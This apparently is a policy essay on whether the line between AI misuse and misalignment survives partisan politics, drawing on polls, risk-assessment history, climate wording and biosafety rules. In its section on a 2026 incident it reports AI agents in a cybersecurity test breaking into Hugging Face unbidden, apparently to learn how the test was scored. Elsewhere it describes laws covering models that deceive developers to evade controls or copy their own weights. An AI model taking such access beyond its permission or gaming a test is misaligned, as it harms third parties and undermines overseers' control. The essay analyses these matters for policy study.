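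Data centres don't fit that account so well. Trump has praised them, but CBS News found that most Republicans who voted also opposed having one in their area. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at the *Newsweek* event that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the local votes. But *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that an exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. Climate Power has an interest in that result, but if it's right, voters of both parties can dislike the same data centre and still trust one party more to deal with it.

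The legislators in Jacobson's study showed a similar pattern years earlier. When asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to a looser approach, compared with only 38% of Republicans.

The same survey also contains a hint about mechanism. Jacobson and colleagues asked whether the risks of particular uses of AI outweighed the benefits.

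| Use of AI | Democrats who said the risks were greater | Republicans who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Police use | 51% | 18% |
| Automation of jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |

The two big partisan gaps concern the state's use of force, where much of the worry is about what officials will do with the technology. The parties hardly differed on self-driving cars, where the usual fear is that the machine will go wrong. Perhaps Americans will divide by party over misuse sooner than over misalignment, because they already disagree about whom to trust with power. Ngo suspected something like this when he worried that AI safety would split into two camps.

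Five questions put to 129 people are weak evidence for that interpretation. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answering, each of the two large gaps has a margin of error of about 17 points. People may also fear that an autonomous weapon will malfunction, as well as that someone will misuse it, so the uses don't separate neatly into the two kinds of risk.

None of the 2026 polls in the first table includes a question about mechanism, such as whether an AI system could pursue aims its makers never intended, or whether that worries people more than criminals using chatbots. The third prediction may therefore look successful partly because pollsters have asked about remedies but not mechanism, so their results couldn't show a party gap on mechanism.

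### What people called the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This looks like misalignment under the definitions in Google DeepMind's safety paper, because no user had ordered the attack and the developer hadn't wanted it. The label people choose for such an event could show whether they are using the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

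In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation into the "agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". METR concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to find out how the test was scored. Of the public descriptions, this one comes closest to describing misalignment.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The phrase conveys how serious the event was but not what caused it, so it could equally describe an attack by a criminal using OpenAI's models. It also draws attention to future danger and away from the harm already done, which suits a company facing claims over that harm.

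California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The *Los Angeles Times* summarized the complaint in its headline as building AI "without safeguards". The state's lawyers were describing negligence, which is neither misuse nor misalignment. Krueger had complained in 2023 that those two categories leave out companies that take reckless risks, which is the kind of conduct California alleged.

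All three descriptions can be true, since the company's failure to take precautions may have left the agents with aims of their own. METR was explaining the agents' behaviour, while California has to prove that somebody was at fault. So the different labels aren't evidence that anyone has confused the two risks.

A newspaper reader who knows only that OpenAI lacked safeguards can't tell whether the missing safeguard was a check on customers or a limit on what the agents could access. If lawmakers respond by requiring AI companies to verify their customers' identities, they will be addressing misuse, even though no customer caused the incident.

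### From "safety" to "security"

Governments had begun to change their vocabulary before the campaigns. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse.

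The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation rather than adopting the word "security." At an international summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had said he wasn't there to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity." Jacobson and colleagues cite both the renaming and the American statements in Paris as signs that policy is shifting.

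"Security" usually implies an enemy, so the name of the UK's AI Security Institute suggests misuse more than misalignment. But in July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research into keeping AI systems under human control. Its staff evidently still distinguish between the two risks.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thinks policymakers know misuse better than misalignment. That is plausible, because misuse resembles crimes that governments already handle. Police are familiar with fraud, and treaties cover chemical weapons, but no ministry has decades of experience with software that pursues its own aims.

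A politician can leave out misalignment without confusing it with misuse. The distinction then survives, but misalignment gets less attention. If funding follows attention, the practical result could be just as bad as if the two had been confused, and a survey designed to detect confusion would miss it.

### How AI differs from the earlier hazards

Comparisons with GM crops or nuclear waste have limits. A laboratory can measure what is in a barrel of waste, and anyone with the equipment can repeat the test. To tell misuse from misalignment, investigators need to know what a user asked for, what the model did and how its developer had trained it, and the developer usually holds those records. A public that distrusts AI companies may therefore not believe even a correct answer.

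Seed companies and nuclear utilities told people that their products were safe, but some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the executives who build it. Persily thought these warnings had reinforced people's anxieties. They also make it harder for a party to treat concern about AI as hostility to business, because businesses are on both sides. Anthropic gave money to one network of super PACs, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the network's opponent.

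AI has far more uses than a vaccine or a reactor. A legislator can link it to schools, policing, employment or defence, each of which has its own history of party conflict. That gives campaigners more ways to start or avoid a partisan fight. AI also changes quickly. Europe took more than thirty years to move from its first GMO law to a separate category for gene editing, and an AI rule that took half as long would probably describe systems no longer in use.

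Blurring the distinction between misuse and misalignment may do less damage in some parts of AI policy than blurring did with plant breeding. Several controls address both risks, so a law requiring those controls could be good even if it didn't mention the distinction. Blurring becomes a problem when a legislature has to choose between controls.

### Can AI avoid becoming a party issue?

The groups that share the "pro-safety" label disagree in practice about whether AI safety should be a cause for both parties. Public First holds that it has to be, so it financed Democrats and Republicans through separate super PACs. The AI Populists want the Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Gage reports that the Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, while all ten candidates the populist groups opposed lost.

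These results don't show that partisanship works better. Nine of those ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wider swing to Democrats. Reason notes that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Those Democrats may also have been running in harder races.

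People who think party division is avoidable can point to how often politicians and voters have departed from the usual party lines. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes how Congress almost unanimously defeated a moratorium on state AI laws, and how a Republican president then challenged those laws by executive order, against the wishes of voters in states run by both parties. Jacobson and colleagues argue that the early cooperation came from choices by politicians and campaigners, so others could make similar choices.

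The early agreement between Republicans and Democrats may not last. Some of it has been called a "pseudo-consensus", because Republicans could accept a mild rule as the end of the matter while Democrats saw it as a first step. Such agreement is likely to break down when someone proposes the second step. AI companies also now lobby in a more coordinated way, and the industries that once wanted protection from AI may adapt or disappear.

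The politicians now preparing for 2028 present AI as a subject on which their own party should lead. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the midterms gave Democrats a mandate they must act on before the next presidential election. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote a counterpart whose title is about helping America win the AI race safely. Both parties claim safety, which is encouraging, but Moran ties it to a race. In the Politico poll, Trump's voters in particular prioritized staying ahead of other countries, including China. This disagreement is about what to give up for safety, and it could become bitter even between people who agree on every technical point.

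Some party division over AI policy therefore looks hard to avoid and has probably begun, but it needn't harm the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Republicans who reject the scientific account of global warming still separate the warming from its cause, partly because their party's position depends on the difference. No party's position on AI yet depends on whether a person or a system initiates the harm, so neither party has much reason to explain the distinction to its voters. That could change in 2027. According to Newsroom America, Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill on the most advanced models in the first months of the year and thinks President Trump might even sign it.

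## How have experts kept risk distinctions in use, and what has worked?

If neither party has a reason to explain the difference between misuse and misalignment, experts will mostly have to do it. Experts in other fields have tried to protect their distinctions by separating scientific findings from policy decisions, fixing the meaning of words, changing names, writing definitions into law and keeping decisions away from politicians. Each method has worked somewhere, usually among officials and specialists, but there is much less evidence that any of them changes how the public thinks.

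### Separating findings from decisions

In the early 1980s, American regulators faced bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Critics suspected officials of bending the science to suit decisions they had already made, and some wanted a separate central body to take over the scientific work. Congress ordered a study, which a National Research Council committee that included Paul Slovic published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

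The committee distinguished estimating the harm a hazard does (risk assessment) from deciding what to do about it (risk management). If a solvent gets into a town's water, assessors ask whether it causes cancer, how the risk rises with the dose, how much of it people drink, and how large the resulting risk is. Managers then consider this estimate along with the cost of filters and the residents' anger. The committee wanted agencies to maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two tasks, but advised against moving the assessors to another organisation, where they would be slower to answer regulators' questions.

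This separation can protect risk distinctions because it lets officials set strict rules without misdescribing the hazard. For instance, the European Parliament could have restricted herbicide-tolerant crops openly, as a policy choice, without putting one-letter gene edits in a category meant for complex edits.

But assessment also involves judgement. Assessors usually have to estimate the risk from a tiny dose by extrapolating from large doses, and the data often can't show which curve is right. The committee advised agencies to publish rules for such choices in advance. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the 1983 definitions spread widely, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was the only federal agency to adopt the recommended guidelines for cancer. California published its own in 1985, partly to make clear that its staff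 weren't tailoring assessments to decisions they had already made.

Publishing an assumption also shows opponents what to challenge. One such assumption is that every dose of radiation adds some risk, which President Trump ordered regulators to reconsider in 2025. Such a challenge doesn't necessarily mean the method has failed, since both sides can see what they are arguing about.

The process can also be slow. In 2009 the National Academies reported that major assessments of some chemicals took more than ten years. The one for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, had been under way since the 1980s. Community groups, companies and consumers had often lost touch with the work. The Academies recommended keeping the 1983 scheme but bringing assessors, managers and affected groups together at the start.

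The European Union separated the roles more firmly. barfblog's *eu vs north america uses of risk analysis* (2014) quotes a European statement calling the separation "fundamental and enshrined in law". The European Food Safety Authority assesses GM crops, and national governments then vote on them. The authority has usually found no safety problem, but the governments have usually failed to reach the majority they need to approve or reject the crop. The separation protected the assessments from the governments but didn't lead the governments to follow them.

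Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, argues that decision makers can't get the rules they intend if they can't see where the science ends and value judgements begin. The benefit of making that boundary clear goes to officials, though, and the 1983 committee correctly warned that even much better assessments would not end controversy.

### Giving words fixed meanings

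The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, gives its authors a fixed scale of probability words. It runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (a chance below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%).

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as intended. They showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the terms were meant to convey. Some people saw only the terms, some could also look up the IPCC's numerical definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

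| Term | What the IPCC means | Median answer, no numbers in the sentence | Median answer, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When IPCC sentences contained no numbers, readers gave the same median estimate for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting numbers beside the words helped readers distinguish the two terms, though most still took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the IPCC intended. Letting readers look up the scale helped only slightly.

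Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences to get enough "unlikely" statements, and some became harder to read than the originals because of awkward double negatives. But the basic result held up in a much larger survey. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, and in every sample readers took the probabilities to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the terms as the IPCC meant them, and 40% did so when they also saw the numbers. Adding the numbers is a very easy change that helps, but most people still misread the terms.

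Budescu also recommended changing the definitions to match ordinary speech. A scale based on how Americans use the words matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations, while the IPCC's scale matched 26%. The IPCC kept its own scale, and its 2021 report on climate science still gave the numbers mainly in a footnote.

Readers who know the numerical probability of an outcome may still draw the wrong conclusion from the word used to describe it. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) found in eight experiments with 4,150 people that participants saw less scientific consensus behind an outcome described as "unlikely" than behind one with "a small probability" (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). Euronews (2025) explains that people often use "unlikely" to express doubt about what someone has just told them.

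AI experts who borrowed the IPCC's scale would soon have this problem. A 30% chance of losing control of an AI system counts as "unlikely" on that scale, and many readers would conclude that experts doubted it could happen. The scale also describes only a hazard's probability, not its kind, so it would help distinguish misuse from misalignment only if experts gave a separate probability for each.

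### Changing the name

Nuclear magnetic resonance uses a strong magnet and radio waves to get a signal from the nuclei of atoms. Hospital scanners that use it involve no X-rays or radioactive material, so the word "nuclear" suggested a danger they didn't pose. In the early 1980s, a few years after the accident at Three Mile Island, hospital doctors renamed the technique magnetic resonance imaging, or MRI, to reassure patients. Chemists still use the old name.

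No one tested whether patients would have refused MRI scans under the old name, nuclear magnetic resonance. The change therefore doesn't prove that a new name can rescue a technology from a bad association, though people often cite it as proof. The new name was more informative for patients, and nobody campaigned against it. But patients still go to nuclear medicine departments, which do give them radioactive substances. Radiologists may also have wanted a name that didn't suggest the scanners belonged to those departments.

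A new name is most likely to help when it corrects a mistake and nobody has a reason to oppose it. In 1991 the Water Environment Federation, an American association of sewage professionals, chose "biosolids" as a name for treated sewage sludge after collecting more than 250 suggestions. Treated sludge does differ from raw sludge, so there was a real distinction to preserve. But critics were worried about industrial chemicals that could remain after treatment, and they cited the search for a nicer word as evidence that the industry had something to hide. The term "precision breeding" has met similar resistance from opponents, who say "new GMOs" instead.

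*How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (2025) reports that clearer wording helped people understand some climate terms but not others, and didn't make them any more willing to act sustainably.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to using "safety" only for the risk of human extinction, because biased policing software threatens people's safety too. They also consider "misalignment" too mild a word for a system that unfairly deprives someone of a job. They warn that this vocabulary makes researchers more likely to sort themselves into two hostile camps. "Loss of control", the term many officials now prefer, is easier for outsiders to understand than "misalignment" but covers less, since a biased lending model can be misaligned while its owners remain fully in control of it.

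### Writing the line into law

A legal definition that people have to apply lasts longer than a name. When a law imposes different duties for two hazards, companies have to decide which one they face, and officials have to check. The Montreal Protocol did this by setting separate limits for CFCs and halons. AI rules now name both malicious use and loss of control, but few impose different duties for each.

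| Document | Malicious use | Loss of control | Do different duties follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | "Malicious use", a category of its own | AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", listed among malfunctions | No, because it imposes no duties |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Weapons and cyberattack risks, including lower barriers "for malicious actors" | People "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Mostly not |
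| California's SB 53, 2025 | "Expert-level assistance" with weapons of mass destruction | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Yes, for some reports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Safeguards against "malicious users" | Safeguards against "a misaligned model" | Yes, but the company sets them |

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It makes no policy recommendations, much as the National Research Council wanted risk assessors to stay separate from risk managers. It gives governments a shared vocabulary that they don't have to use.

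Companies can voluntarily follow the EU code to show that they meet the safety requirements of the AI Act. A company that signs has to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The procedure is the same for each: the company analyses the risk, decides whether it is acceptable, reduces it and reports on it. The tests can still differ greatly, since checking whether a model would help a terrorist is unlike checking whether it would resist being switched off.

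Elsewhere the code deliberately treats the two alike. A company has five days to report a serious security breach, including "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, which covers both a thief stealing the model and a model copying itself. The first report should probably be equally urgent in both cases, but a company could follow this rule without ever having to say which had happened.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. Its reporting duties make sense only if one separates misalignment from misuse. Developers must report a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The largest developers must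 also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers.

One part of the same law covers both misuse and misalignment. It applies when a model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal could give an agent its orders and leave it unsupervised, or the agent could start the attack by itself. The definition depends on whether anyone was supervising the model, not on who wanted the attack, which is what separates misuse from misalignment. As Ngo had pointed out, the two can look identical once an agent is working alone.

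The companies' own frameworks separate misuse from misalignment most clearly. OpenAI lists measures against malicious users, such as monitoring accounts and giving sensitive abilities only to trusted customers, and separate measures against a misaligned model, such as oversight that would catch the model and system designs that limit what it could do. Google DeepMind's framework also treats the two risks separately, though its methods for misalignment are more exploratory. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which gives these distinctions some legal force. But a company can rewrite its framework, and OpenAI's allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

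It is too early to know whether any of this will make the distinction last. The rules are new, and the distinction carries few separate duties, so there has been little chance to see how much the law can help preserve it.

### What happened to biosafety and biosecurity

Research on dangerous germs is the closest comparison, because it involves the same division between accident and intent. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as reducing the risk of "unintentional exposure", release or harm, and biosecurity as protecting dangerous material against theft, misuse and "intentional release".

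Biosafety and biosecurity need different controls. Air filters and sealed rooms keep a germ from escaping but don't prevent an employee from stealing it. Background checks and locked freezers may stop the thief, but they don't protect a worker whose glove tears. American biosafety rules grew out of laboratory infections and the 1970s debates over gene splicing, while biosecurity rules expanded rapidly after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001.

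"Gain of function" is a loose term for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. Many are harmless, so officials have repeatedly tried to define the dangerous ones.

| Year | American policy | What it covered | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Policy on "dual use research of concern" | Listed germs and toxins, in work whose results someone could directly misapply | Deliberate harm |
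| 2014 | Pause in funding | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals | Mainly accidents, after lapses at federal laboratories |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Work expected to create or use enhanced versions of them | Both |
| 2024 | Combined policy | Separate categories for dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens | Both |
| 2026 | Ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Work that could produce any of seven outcomes and do serious harm to society | Both |

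Biosafety and biosecurity had therefore begun to share policies before COVID-19, but the pandemic changed the politics. Some people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where American money had paid for some work on bat coronaviruses. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, accused Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, of funding gain-of-function research there. Fauci denied it, using the narrow official definition from 2017, while Paul was using the broad everyday one. In 2024 a senior official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told Congress that the agency had funded such research in the generic sense of the term, but not in the regulatory sense.

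Both answers were defensible, but most viewers had no way of knowing that there were two definitions. Experts had given a technical meaning to a phrase that already had a plain one, and they sounded evasive when they relied on the technical meaning in public. "Loss of control" and "safety" also have everyday meanings that compete with their technical ones, though "misalignment" does not.

Republicans became more likely than Democrats to believe that the virus came from a laboratory, and some people who believed this later ran health policy. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, had both asserted that this kind of research created the virus (Reason, 2025). In May 2025 President Trump issued an order with a broader definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, which the 2026 policy applies across the government. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for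 Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition.

The U.S. Government policy defines biosafety and biosecurity separately, but its ban doesn't depend on either definition, so it makes no difference whether the fear is of a leak or a theft. The ban applies to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily. Work that might produce one of these outcomes can go ahead only after an independent board confirms that it falls outside the ban.

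Banning the creation of a germ prevents both its accidental escape and its misuse, and it would be a mistake to insist on separate rules where one rule covers both risks. The distinction between accident and misuse matters more for research that the board allows. The policy's examples of safeguards for that research are cybersecurity, restricted access to laboratories, limits on sharing technology and care over publication. These mostly guard against misuse, although the public dispute was about a suspected accident. Other rules still cover containment, so the practical effect of this imbalance may be small.

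The policy also forbids federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", whatever organism is involved. Officials can't easily inspect laboratories in a hostile country, which is a fair reason for caution. But the ban also covers harmless experiments on plants, so in this part of the policy politicians have replaced a distinction between kinds of research with one between countries.

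Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) describes the general change as a move from a limited list of germs to the possible consequences of the research. Consequences are closer to what people fear, but a list is easier to apply because a scientist can check it in a minute, while experts may disagree about what an experiment could lead to. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports experts' concern that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology has given a similar warning, according to *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* (Healthcare Purchasing News).

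The older distinction has survived best where separate duties depend on it. The new policy leaves in place the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to register certain germs and has the government check the people who handle them. Those checks exist because of biosecurity, and the dispute over "gain of function" has not removed them. This gives some support for writing distinctions into law, though a future Congress could change that law.

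### Keeping decisions quiet

Many distinctions last because few people hear about them, as happened with the school requirements for hepatitis B vaccination and the case-by-case exemptions for weakly radioactive products. In a specialist agency, the people who apply a distinction usually understand it, and no one gains votes by ignoring it.

A disadvantage of deciding quietly is that people who later discover the decision may reject the distinction along with it. Under the 2017 guidance on pandemic pathogens, a federal panel reviewed risky experiments in private. In 2019 journalists at *Science* found that it had approved two bird flu projects without announcing it. Scientists who wanted stricter limits complained that nobody outside government could see who had made the decision or why. The panel may well have judged the risks correctly, but it had no public record to cite when the argument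 over Wuhan began a year later. The 2026 policy requires its new board to publish its recommendations yearly, without sensitive details.

A quiet venue also protects a distinction only as long as the same sort of people run it. Kennedy replaced the government's entire vaccine committee within months of taking office. The committee had been quiet partly because politicians had chosen not to interfere, a choice they could reverse.

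For AI, the least public venue is a company's own safety team. It can change its definitions quickly as models change, which a legislature can't. But it has the least claim to decide for everyone else, because the company profits from the systems it is classifying. After an election in which candidates campaigned against the power of AI companies, a distinction found only in company documents would probably be easy to dismiss. State legislators have shown that a vague description of AI's risks can help a first law pass, so experts may be tempted to settle the fine distinctions later, in private. That could work for a while, but if the details then surprised the politicians who had voted for the law, experts would lose some of the trust they needed.

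### When defending a line makes things worse

Two scholars of science and politics have questioned whether experts should defend such boundaries at all. One of them, Daniel Sarewitz, argued in 2004 that science often makes environmental controversies worse. Researchers can study a complicated hazard in several legitimate ways, and each side can pick the work that fits its values. For example, a plant geneticist and an ecologist ask different questions about a GM crop and may reach different conclusions about whether to worry. More research then gives both sides more to cite. Sarewitz wanted people to argue openly about their values first, then use science to help reach the goals they had agreed on.

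In 1987 Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, described how American scientists, officials and companies fought over where science stops and policy begins. She examined several boundaries, including the one between risk assessment and risk management. Calling a question scientific gives scientists the authority to answer it. In her view, an expert who defends such a boundary is also defending a claim about who gets to decide, and opponents who notice this will fight harder.

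In the dispute over nuclear waste "below regulatory concern," critics wanted to know why nobody had consulted them, and better dose calculations were no answer to that question.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans replied to this line of thinking in 2002. They accepted that the public should decide what to do about a technology, but argued that some of the questions involved are technical, and that people with relevant experience, with or without degrees, answer them better. Jasanoff answered the following year that someone still has to decide which questions count as technical, and that this choice is also political.

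She is right about that, but some of the distinctions experts draw don't depend on taste. For example, banning a customer won't stop an AI model that attacks hospitals without being asked to, regardless of how people feel about AI companies.

Values affect other decisions, such as how much risk to accept and whose intentions count. Google DeepMind's definitions, for example, leave out a developer who intends harm. An activist who objects to that may understand the technology but not trust the developer. Explaining the difference between misuse and misalignment would not answer that objection. Experts could concede the point about developers, change the definitions, and still insist that a model that acts against everyone's wishes needs a different remedy from a person who gives it bad orders.
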